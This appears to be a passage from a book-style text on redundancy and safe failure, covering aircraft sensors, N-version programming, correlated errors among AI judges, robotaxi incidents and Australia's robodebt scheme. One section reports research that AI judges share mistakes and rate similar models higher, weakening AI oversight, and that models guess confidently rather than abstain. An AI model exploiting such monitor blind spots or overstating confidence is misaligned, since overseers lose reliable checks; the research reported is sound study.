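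The simulator tests behind the "major" rating also made the pilots' job too easy. Boeing reproduced the movement of the tail but not the failed vane that might cause it. On the real flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, and alerts about conflicting airspeeds and altitudes. The fault that activated MCAS therefore also distracted the pilots who were supposed to correct it. Of the three crews that faced this fault, only the one on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight landed safely, after cutting off the motor that moved the tail.

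Boeing changed MCAS to compare the aircraft's two angle-of-attack vanes, and it can't operate if they differ by 5.5° or more (Shepardson, 2019). In both crashes, they differed by far more than that. But comparing two vanes can't detect an error they share, and a vote among three can fail for the same reason. In November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 with three vanes was climbing when two of them froze at nearly the same angle. The computers used those two, ignored the correct third, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew recovered.

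### The arithmetic of shared causes

The safety device in the earlier example had a probability of failure on demand of 0.0088, or about one failure in 114 demands. Suppose a plant fits two of them, and either can prevent the accident. If they fail independently, multiplying their probabilities gives about one failure of the pair in 13,000 demands. The true figure is slightly worse if staff test both devices on the same day each year, because both are then most likely to be broken just before the test. With λ as the failure rate and T as the time between tests, λ × T is 0.0175, and the pair's average probability of failure over the year is (λ × T)² / 3, which is about 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 demands.

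Some causes disable both devices in a redundant pair, such as a bad batch of relays or a technician who makes the same mistake on each. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a device's failures that come from shared causes. If β is 10%, one in ten of the device's failures comes from a shared cause.

1. Shared failures: β × λ × T / 2 = 0.1 × 0.0088 = 0.00088.
2. Separate failures that happen to overlap: ((1 − β) × λ × T)² / 3 = (0.9 × 0.0175)² / 3 = 0.00008.
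3. Total: 0.00096, or about one failure in 1,040 demands.

Shared causes account for a tenth of each device's failures, but for more than nine-tenths of the cases where both devices fail at once. Adding a third device of the same kind would hardly help.

| Devices fitted | Demands per failure if no causes are shared | Demands per failure if 10% of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 | 114 |
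| 2 | 9,800 | 1,040 |
| 3 | 740,000 | 1,140 |

Halving β to 5% would reduce failures much more, since both devices would then fail on only about one in 1,900 demands. The plant would do better to buy its second device from another manufacturer, and have a different technician service it, than to buy a third device.

A β of 10% might be reasonable for wear and careless maintenance, but it is far too low for software, because two copies of one program contain the same mistakes. It is also too low for attacks, because someone who can break into one device can usually break into an identical one.

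### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Separate teams can instead write their own programs from the same specification, and a voter can compare the results. Advocates of this method, called N-version programming, expected the programs to fail more or less independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that expectation.

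John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. The 27 students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared its output with that of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

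Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Given their individual failure rates, independent programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the common faults appeared at both universities, which are on opposite sides of the country. The students seem to have found the same things difficult. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is mathematically valid, but very small angles have almost identical cosines, and the difference is lost when a computer rounds them. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and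 forgot that an angle of 180° also means a straight line. About half of the faults affected two or more programs. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming shared several faults with others.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and some of his former students objected that the programming had been casual, the problem small and the testing inadequate. In their own experiment, six teams wrote programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

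In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that their critics should have counted how often programs fail on the same input, because such failures can make a vote fail even when the programs' faults are different. The UCLA team had published no test of whether failures were independent. The team's 64-page specification also dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programs less room to differ. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

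The critics were right that one small problem cannot settle the matter, as Knight and Leveson had said themselves. But the critics' claim that a stricter process would have produced independent failures was a conjecture.

Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed about once in 1,400 inputs, and a vote among three failed about once in 25,000. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once in 900,000. Voting therefore reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 17, while a designer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of more than 600. The improvement may still be worth the money, although few researchers had compared it with spending the same amount on better testing.

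Two programs are also useful without a vote if the system can switch to a safe state when they disagree. Swedish State Railways used a pair to control signals around Gothenburg, and turned the lights red whenever the two disagreed. This catches any mistake that only one program makes, and a false alarm only delays a train.

### Can one AI model check another?

Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and people have started to generate many from one specification, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. Developers also use AI models to judge the work of other models, sometimes in panels that vote. Both practices depend on the models making different mistakes.

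In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong pick the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of results, from 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

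The random baseline makes this look somewhat worse than it is, because some wrong answers seem plausible to everybody. Still, the consequences can be serious for the person being judged. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate CVs against job descriptions. They simulated 20 firms, each using one of the models, picked at random, to select the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' preferences had been unrelated. A claimant who appealed one model's refusal to another model could likewise be refused again.

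A judge that shares a model's mistakes will tend to mark them as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which nine models marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the right answers. The paper measures how similar each judge was to each model using separate multiple-choice results, after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The correlation between similarity and the judge's marks averaged 0.84. Part of this arises because better models resemble the judges more and also deserve higher marks, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate.

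Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Their data is correlational and the models are now old, but newer ones seem to have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. The three models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

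Statisticians can express such a panel as an equivalent number of independent judges. With n judges and an average correlation ρ between their errors, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The correlation among those three models was 0.56, so the panel was equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. Adding judges with the same correlation ρ can never raise that number above 1/ρ, much as β limits what extra safety devices can achieve. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding similar models could never raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous answers were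 wrong 9% of the time.

A vote can also do worse than its best member. *Nine Judges* found that the panel did about as well as the best single model on one dataset and worse on two others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

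*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that committees of dissimilar models keep their errors separate enough for voting to work. Hossain and colleagues found some support for this. Small models that anyone can download shared few errors with the leading ones, and adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models also made more errors, and the panel's accuracy rose only from 90% to 91.5%, below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached by themselves.

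The benefits office could give each model a veto instead of a vote, so that any objection holds the claim. This would catch every error except those that all the models share. But Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on only 319 of the 1,000 questions, and at that rate the office would hold about 68,000 of its 100,000 daily claims. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so the models should agree more often on ordinary claims. Even so, giving many models a veto could hold more claims than the office can handle.

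### Parts that send conflicting answers

A simple vote relies on something trustworthy to collect the votes. If the components instead have to agree by sending messages to each other, one that an attacker controls can send "pay" to one component and "refuse" to another. This is called a Byzantine failure, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who have to agree on a plan even though some of them are traitors.

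A system has Byzantine fault tolerance if its working members can agree regardless of what the faulty ones send. Tolerating f arbitrary failures generally takes 3f + 1 members, so four members can tolerate one failure and seven can tolerate two. For example, if four servers keep the office's list of approved payments and an attacker controls one of them, the other three can still agree on the list.

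1. The attacker's server may send nothing, so the group must be able to act on three votes out of four.
2. Any two groups of three have at least two servers in common.
3. The attacker controls at most one of those two, so at least one of them is working properly.
4. A working server votes for only one version of the list, so two conflicting versions can't both get three votes.

With only three servers, the group would have to act on two votes. Two pairs of servers might share only the attacker's server, which could vote for a different version in each pair.

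The proof assumes that only a limited number of servers fail, whatever the cause. If all four servers run the same program and it has a security flaw, an attacker can use that flaw to take over all four, and the guarantee no longer applies. Increasing the number of servers to seven would not help if they all ran that program.

Working servers can also agree on a wrong decision. If four of them receive the same forged payslip, they will agree to pay the claim. By the formula, Kohli's nine judges should tolerate two arbitrary failures, but all nine were wrong together on 5% of the questions.

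### Making the checks different

Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers look for causes that could disable several parts at once and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the parts different. Superficial differences may do very little to prevent shared errors. In the main test by Hossain and colleagues, AI judges given different styles of prompt shared their errors just as much as judges given the same style.

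Giving the checks different data is usually a better first step. Two programs that read the same payslip will probably both accept it, however different their code is. A bank's record of the wages is harder for the gang to falsify. It also shows the date of payment, which would help the claimant whose March wages arrived in April.

Checks are also less likely to fail together if they use different methods, as a language model and a plain rule do. A persuasive letter might get a false income past several models, but it has no effect on a rule that caps each payment at the maximum benefit. The rule has its own blind spots, and it can repeat a mistake in the specification. If officials write robodebt's assumption about income into the specification, both the rule and the model will apply it.

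Physical measurements are harder to arrange for benefits, but they work well for machines. Boeing's new 737-10 still has two vanes, but five software monitors also check whether each vane's behavior is physically plausible. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) explains that a vane should swing up briefly as the aircraft lifts off, then settle near zero once the aircraft has gained speed. A vane that hits a bird may jump to a very high reading and lose the electric current that keeps it free of ice. If a vane fails one of these checks, the software rejects its data and alerts the pilots to which side has failed.

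Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and concluded that the monitors would have caught every vane failure in them. This is good evidence that the monitors would catch the kinds of failure that have already happened, but weaker evidence that they would catch new ones. Europe's regulator accepted the design without a third vane, according to FlightGlobal. This seems sensible, because a third vane of the same type could freeze along with the other two, as the Lufthansa flight showed. Three years after the FAA certifies the 737-10, US law will start to require this system, or an equivalent, on every 737 MAX in service (Federal Register, 2025).

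The office can measure how much its checks differ. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with known answers to find the mistakes that judges share, and the office could do this with planted claims. Suppose it plants 1,000 forgeries and each of two checks misses 100. If the checks were independent, the second would catch about 90 of the 100 that the first missed. If it catches only 40, both checks miss the other 60, and the office should replace one of them before paying for a third. The result applies only to forgeries like the ones planted, so the office would have to keep inventing new ones, as the gang does.

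## Stopping safely when nobody can take over

A safe state is a condition that a system can enter on its own and remain in without causing serious harm. When two checks disagree about a benefits claim, holding the payment until someone looks at it may not be safe, because a claimant whose payment is held on a Friday evening may wait until Monday for the rent money. Some systems have an obvious safe state, but others have none, and their designers have to keep them running after something breaks.

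### Ways to fail

A fail-safe system moves to a harmless condition when it fails. On a heavy truck, compressed air holds back springs that would otherwise apply the brakes. If a hose leaks, the pressure drops and the springs stop the truck, without any sensor or computer having to detect the leak.

A fail-silent system gives either a correct output or none. In an Airbus flight control computer, two channels calculate the same command, and the computer disconnects itself if their results differ. Another computer then takes over. Fail-silent design can do harm when every part shuts down at once, as happened at Facebook on 4 October 2021. Each of its address servers, which other computers use to find the company on the internet, withdrew from service if it lost contact with the data centres. This rule was sensible for a single faulty server. When a maintenance error cut the whole internal network,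 all the servers withdrew, and Facebook was unreachable for about six hours.

A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure. Some airliners can land automatically in fog so thick that the pilots see almost nothing. If the equipment stopped working 50 feet above the runway, the pilots would have little chance of taking over, so these aircraft carry enough duplicate equipment to finish the landing after any single failure. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) uses a further category, fail-degraded, for a system that performs below its normal standard but stays safe. For example, a car with one broken sensor might drive to a garage at half speed.

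A hospital ventilator and an aircraft in flight have no harmless way to stop. Other systems can stop, but any way of stopping leaves someone worse off. An electric lock that opens in a power cut lets people escape a fire but also lets thieves in. If a benefits office's software fails, holding every claim for a day or two is better than refusing or paying them all, but the delay becomes harmful within a week.

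Stopping partway through a job can also do damage. If the software halts halfway through a batch of 80,000 payments and starts again from the beginning, 40,000 people get paid twice. To prevent this, the office can give each payment a unique number and have the bank reject repeats.

### When a system should decline to decide

Software that works as designed can still receive a case it cannot decide. It may then be better for the software to abstain, which usually means passing the case to a person. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, worked out when a system should abstain.

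Let a correct decision cost nothing, a wrong one cost 1, and abstaining cost d. If the system is right with probability p, deciding costs 1 − p on average. Deciding is at least as cheap as abstaining when 1 − p ≤ d, which means

p ≥ 1 − d

Suppose a wrong decision costs $200 in appeals and hardship, and a caseworker's review costs $20. Then d is 0.1, and the software should decide only when it is at least 90% confident. At 95% confidence, deciding costs $10 on average, which is less than the review, but at 80% it costs $40, which is more.

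These figures assume the caseworker is always right. If caseworkers get 5% of referred claims wrong, the expected loss from abstaining is 0.15 and the threshold falls to 85%. Reviewers may do much worse, as Yan's participants did with the actions referred to them.

The rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad, but the office can adapt it. If a wrong refusal counts as a loss of 1, a wrong payment as 0.2 and a review still as 0.1, the software should refuse a claim only when the chance that the claimant is eligible is 10% or less. It should pay when the chance is at least 50%, and refer the claims in between for review.

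A more serious difficulty is that p must be the real probability of being right, but the software supplies only an estimate. A system is calibrated if, when it reports 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. If the office's software is right only 75% of the time at that level, it will decide those claims at an average cost of 0.25, when referring them would have cost 0.1. Training can make calibration worse. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on a set of exam questions, but much less so after the training that turned it into an assistant.

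The office can correct for this using old claims. If the software was right on 90% of the old claims for which it reported 97% confidence, the office can set the threshold at 97%. But the correction works only for claims that resemble the old ones. After a change in the law, the software may report 99% confidence and be wrong every time. In 2019 Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that a common type of neural network reports almost total confidence for nearly any input far enough from its training data. A separate test for unfamiliar claims would catch some of these cases, but not the gang's forgeries, which are made to look as familiar as possible.

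Language models have tended to abstain too rarely. In September 2025 OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column applies Chow's costs to those results, with d = 0.1.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 0.31 |
| A model that never answers | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.10 |

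The older model, o4-mini, got slightly more answers right and nearly three times as many wrong. Scored this way, both models did worse than a model that never answers. The test exaggerates the problem because its designers chose questions that were hard for an earlier model. OpenAI's researchers partly blame the way developers score models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one, so a model loses nothing by guessing. The researchers propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 90%, which is Chow's rule with d at 0.1.

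AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of 20 models, included many questions that nobody could answer, such as ones that left out a necessary fact or assumed something false. Training models to reason at length made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. Careful instructions helped somewhat. Newer models may do better, but the office would have to test them on its own claims.

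### Spacecraft safe mode

A radio signal from a spacecraft near Pluto takes about four and a half hours to reach Earth, and a reply takes just as long. Engineers therefore design spacecraft to enter a safe mode without waiting for instructions.

1. Detect the fault. Software watches for signs such as a weak battery, a wrong orientation, or a computer that has stopped sending its regular signal.
2. Shed tasks. The spacecraft abandons its stored list of commands and turns off its scientific instruments.
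3. Keep power and communication. It points its solar panels, if it has any, at the Sun and its antenna towards Earth, and often switches to a slower but more dependable radio link.
4. Wait. It stays in this condition until engineers send new commands.

NASA's New Horizons spacecraft stopped safely on its own on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to pass Pluto. Compressing data while storing the flyby commands had overloaded its main computer. The spacecraft switched to its backup computer, entered safe mode and signalled Earth. Engineers were out of contact with it for about 80 minutes and restored normal operations by 7 July. The mission missed some minor observations.

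During the flyby, waiting would have ruined the mission because New Horizons was travelling at about 14 kilometres a second and could not go back. For those days, the engineers changed the rule so that the spacecraft would respond to a fault by fixing what it could and rejoining its schedule without contacting Earth. It was fail-safe for most of its journey and as close to fail-operational as the engineers could make it during the flyby.

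Safe mode also depends on nothing else being nearby. A spacecraft can drift for days without getting in anyone's way, but a car in traffic can't.

### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car that cannot finish its trip is supposed to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (BSI, 2020) shows that Britain's standards body, BSI, weakened its definition of the term within months. BSI changed it from a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised", in January 2020, to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, by June.

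The weaker definition is more accurate. Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the name guarantees nothing about the risk, and calls it "at best, a relative statement". Koopman also notes that the engineering document that defines the term excludes safety from its scope. The condition may not be a safe state, since the remaining risk can be higher than anyone would accept.

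UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL (2020), requires developers to present a safety case for a vehicle with no human driver supervising it. The latest edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2023), assumes that nobody is expected to step in during normal driving. Developers therefore can't rely on an attentive person to make up for a poor design, which is what Boeing did with MCAS.

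### The car that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi with no driver or passengers hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructed the events from an investigation that Cruise had commissioned. The times below are measured from when the robotaxi hit her.

- 2.9 seconds before: a Nissan with a human driver hits the pedestrian in the next lane at about 22 mph. The robotaxi's camera records the collision, but the car carries on.
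- 0.8 seconds before: she enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead. Braking immediately would have avoided her, but the car speeds up slightly.
- 0 seconds: the robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs over her. Its software wrongly identifies a side impact.
- 1.78 seconds after: it stops.
- 1.83 seconds after: it starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath.
- Within 5 seconds: remote assistants connect to the car, which is already moving.
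- 8.8 seconds after: it stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

The robotaxi would have been much safer staying where it had first stopped, but after a twentieth of a second it began pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition. Pulling over is usually considerate to other road users. San Francisco officials and residents had complained for months about stranded Cruise cars blocking streets, and Koopman suggests this criticism may have influenced the design.

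If the car had waited about three more seconds, it would have connected to its remote assistants, who could see and hear that it had hit someone. Koopman's shorter account, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), concludes that waiting for their confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. Koopman also recommends that a car stay still after a crash until it has accounted for every pedestrian nearby, including anyone underneath it.

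The investigators identified no hardware or software failure, so a rule that triggers only when a part breaks would not have helped. The software was wrong about an unusual situation despite high confidence, and any threshold based on confidence is weak against such errors. A much simpler check stopped the car. One wheel was spinning because the pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, and the software treated this as a fault and slowed the car to a halt. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

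The investigators correctly stressed that none of this would have happened if the Nissan had not hit her first. Koopman replies that other people's mistakes are a normal part of driving, and that a driverless car has to respond to them reasonably.

### The cars that waited

On 20 December 2025, an outage cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis blocked junctions because they asked for help before moving. The cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and describes the confirmation requests as a precaution from the company's early days.

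Waymo (2026) told California's regulator in a filing that traffic lights started to fail around noon and that its cars coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and replies slowed down, so some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, but doesn't state how many of the 829 cars that spent time in the affected area made them. Waymo adds that not all of these stops happened at dark signals, and that more than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself.

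Waymo told the regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). At a city hearing, a supervisor showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars, and officials said workers had moved more than 60 of the cars by hand (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

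In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). That ratio can work if cars need help at different times. If each car asks for help once an hour and each request takes a minute, the fleet keeps 50 assistants busy. But if a power cut turns off traffic lights and makes 800 of the cars ask every five minutes, the fleet needs nearly 200. The power cut is a common cause that makes many cars need help at once, much as a shared flaw can make redundant computers fail together.

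Chow's d, the harm done by stopping to ask, rose during the evening because each waiting car blocked a junction and each request lengthened the queue for the other cars. The rule for when to ask stayed the same. Waymo chose to give its cars better information rather than let them proceed with less confidence, because a mistake at a junction can kill someone. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations, and an alert warns its staff if requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase.

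The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith raises the harder case of a power cut that also takes down the phone network, which would have left the cars unable to ask anyone. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that a car has not reached a minimal risk condition if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A system that treats each car separately may be unable to clear that kind of jam.

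A fleet can also stop because of a fault in its own system. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan because of what police called a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The cars did not pull over, and some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Passengers called the police, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026).

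Neither "always wait" nor "always clear the road" would have been a good rule, because Cruise's car should have waited and many of Waymo's should have gone. After a collision, moving could be fatal, while a few seconds' delay does little harm. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, delay blocks traffic, and the car's sensors can detect most of the information it needs.

### What the UN rules require

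On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for cars that drive themselves. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that such a car must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that its manufacturer must have an audited safety management system and report on the car's performance in service. The rules consist of Regulation 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26, for countries to write into their own laws. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that both distinguish between systems that can ask a person in the car to take over and systems that cannot.

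The rules use the term "mitigated" risk condition, which no longer implies that the risk is minimal. They specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how it should do so or where it should end up. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lists possible outcomes that include driving to the nearest parking spot, stopping on the shoulder and stopping in the lane, so a car that stopped in the middle lane of a ring road might qualify.

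*ADS* (2026), from the engineering association SAE, identified a related gap in the draft rules. Manufacturers had to report a car that failed to reach the condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. SAE also proposed guidance that every car leaving the circumstances it can handle must aim to stop somewhere safe.

These questions were still open in the autumn. GlobalAutoRegs lists two British papers from the October 2026 session of the UN working group. One is about how to define the mitigated risk condition and what a car must do after reaching it. The other sets out possible requirements for what a car should do when expected remote help does not arrive, which was the problem in San Francisco. In the United States, the federal road safety agency is taking comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include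 chapters on remote assistance and behaviour after a crash.

Regulators also lack figures on how often remote staff step in to help autonomous vehicles. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that seven American companies answered a Senate inquiry in early 2026, and none disclosed this figure. Without it, nobody outside the companies can tell how large a surge their staff could handle.

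### More referrals than staff

The benefits office can face a permanent surge of cases that need staff review. If its software abstains on 3% of claims, it sends 3,000 cases a day to staff who can clear 1,500, so the backlog grows by 1,500 a day. After 20 working days, 30,000 claims are waiting, and a claimant who joins the queue then will wait 20 working days for an answer.

Referred claims are the difficult ones. If each takes 15 minutes, a caseworker clears 32 a day, so the office has about 47 caseworkers and needs 94. Instead of hiring more, it could lower the confidence threshold until the software refers only 1,500 claims a day. The software would make more mistakes, but this may still be the better choice, because a month without money can harm a claimant more than a small risk of a wrong decision. Telling staff to spend half as long on each claim would probably be worse, since the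 office would still pay for the reviews but they would be less useful.

It is often cheaper to remove the cause of the doubt, as Waymo did. If 1,000 of the daily referrals happen because employers' tax returns are a few days late, the software can wait for the returns before it involves a caseworker.

The office also needs spare capacity. Suppose its staff can clear 3,500 claims a day and normally receive 3,000 referrals. If a broken data feed pushes referrals up to 10,000 one day, 6,500 claims are left over, and clearing them at 500 a day takes another 13 working days. Meanwhile, staff should start with the claimants whom delay would hurt most, such as someone facing eviction, rather than work through the queue in order.

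### Attackers who want the system to stop

People can deliberately stop a cautious system, just as they can use up a daily cap with bogus bank changes. In July 2023 activists in San Francisco found that putting a traffic cone on a driverless car's bonnet would stop it. The gang could similarly submit 3,000 illegible claims a day to the benefits office. The software would correctly refer them all to staff, who would then have less time to examine anything else.

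An attacker may also want the system to switch to its fallback because the fallback is weaker. In 2014, web browsers tried an older form of encryption if a modern one failed to connect. Google researchers described an attack, which they called POODLE, in which someone on the same network could block the modern attempts until the browser fell back to an 18-year-old method, then exploit a flaw in that method to steal login details. Browser makers responded by removing it. If the benefits office automatically paid every claim during a breakdown, the gang would have a good reason to cause one.

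Separate limits for each source stop one abuser from using up a cap, and they can also protect reviewers' time. The office could reserve 1,200 of its 1,500 daily reviews for people who already receive benefits and leave 300 for new accounts. The gang's illegible claims would then delay only other new claimants. Requiring new claimants to verify their identity before their claims join the queue would protect some of them from that delay too.

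Partial service means stopping only what the fault affects. With several levels of fallback, the office can choose the mildest one that deals with the problem.

| What has failed | What the office still does | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| One data source, such as employers' returns | Decides claims that don't need that source | Claims that do |
| The eligibility software | Repeats last month's payment to existing claimants | New claims, refusals and changes to bank details |
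| The payment system | Makes small emergency payments by a separate route, such as cash at local offices | All other payments |

Suppose 70,000 of the 100,000 daily claims are renewals by people the office paid last month, and 2% of those people are no longer eligible. If the eligibility software fails for a day, repeating last month's payments sends money to 68,600 eligible people and 1,400 ineligible ones. Stopping all payments would avoid the 1,400 mistakes but leave the 68,600 without money. The gang would gain little by forcing the office to repeat payments, because a new forged claim has no previous payment to repeat, although the office would keep paying any forged claims it had paid last month.

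Each fallback has to work without the part that failed. The office can't repeat last month's payments if the only list of them is inside the broken eligibility software, so it needs a separate copy that an intruder in that software cannot alter. It should also run each fallback on an ordinary day, with staff ready to correct whatever goes wrong.

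## Finding faults afterwards and repairing the damage

The benefits office can let its software decide 100,000 claims a day without a reviewer and still have people examine some of the decisions later. A caseworker who approves claims in advance has about five minutes for each. An auditor who picks a few past decisions can spend an hour on each, phone the employer and ask for bank statements. By then the office has already paid the money or left the claimant without it, so the audit helps only if the office stops the fault, traces everyone it affected and repairs the damage. In two large government schemes, signs of mass error appeared long before anyone took these steps.

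### Robodebt

Australia's robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It assumed that people earn their income evenly over the year, which the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) calls income averaging in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

Suppose a woman is out of work and claims benefits for the first 13 fortnights of a year, then stops claiming when she finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, software that uses this average calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. She receives a demand for $5,850, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

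Under Robodebt, the government made unlawful claims against about 433,000 people and collected money from 381,000 of them. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) uses the Royal Commission's higher count of 794,000 debts and 526,000 people. Carney, a law professor, ruled against the scheme as a tribunal member in 2017. The automated scheme raised about 20,000 debts a week, as many as staff had previously calculated by hand in a year.

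Officials had several warnings.

- Legal advice: in late 2014 the social services department's own lawyers doubted that averaging was lawful. In February 2015 a paper told ministers that the department thought the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet left this out and stated, falsely, that the way of assessing income would not change.
- Existing data: according to Carney, departments already held records showing that many claimants did not have steady incomes.
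- Tribunal rulings: members of the appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. The department did not appeal, which would have made the cases public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains. It simply went on averaging.
- Public complaints: by early 2017 the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent, the Royal Commission found. It also found that the responsible minister's use of the media had discouraged criticism.

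All these warnings relied on officials to act on them, and the government was counting on the scheme for most of A$1.7 billion in savings. The tribunal rulings had a similar weakness to Knight Capital's $2 million position limit, which the firm had not connected to anything that could stop orders. A tribunal member could cancel one person's debt, but the software went on raising others by the same method. The scheme ended only when a case reached the Federal Court in 2019.

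The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). It recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review and rules that independent experts can inspect. It also recommended a body with the power to audit such systems, and a procedure for bringing important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention.

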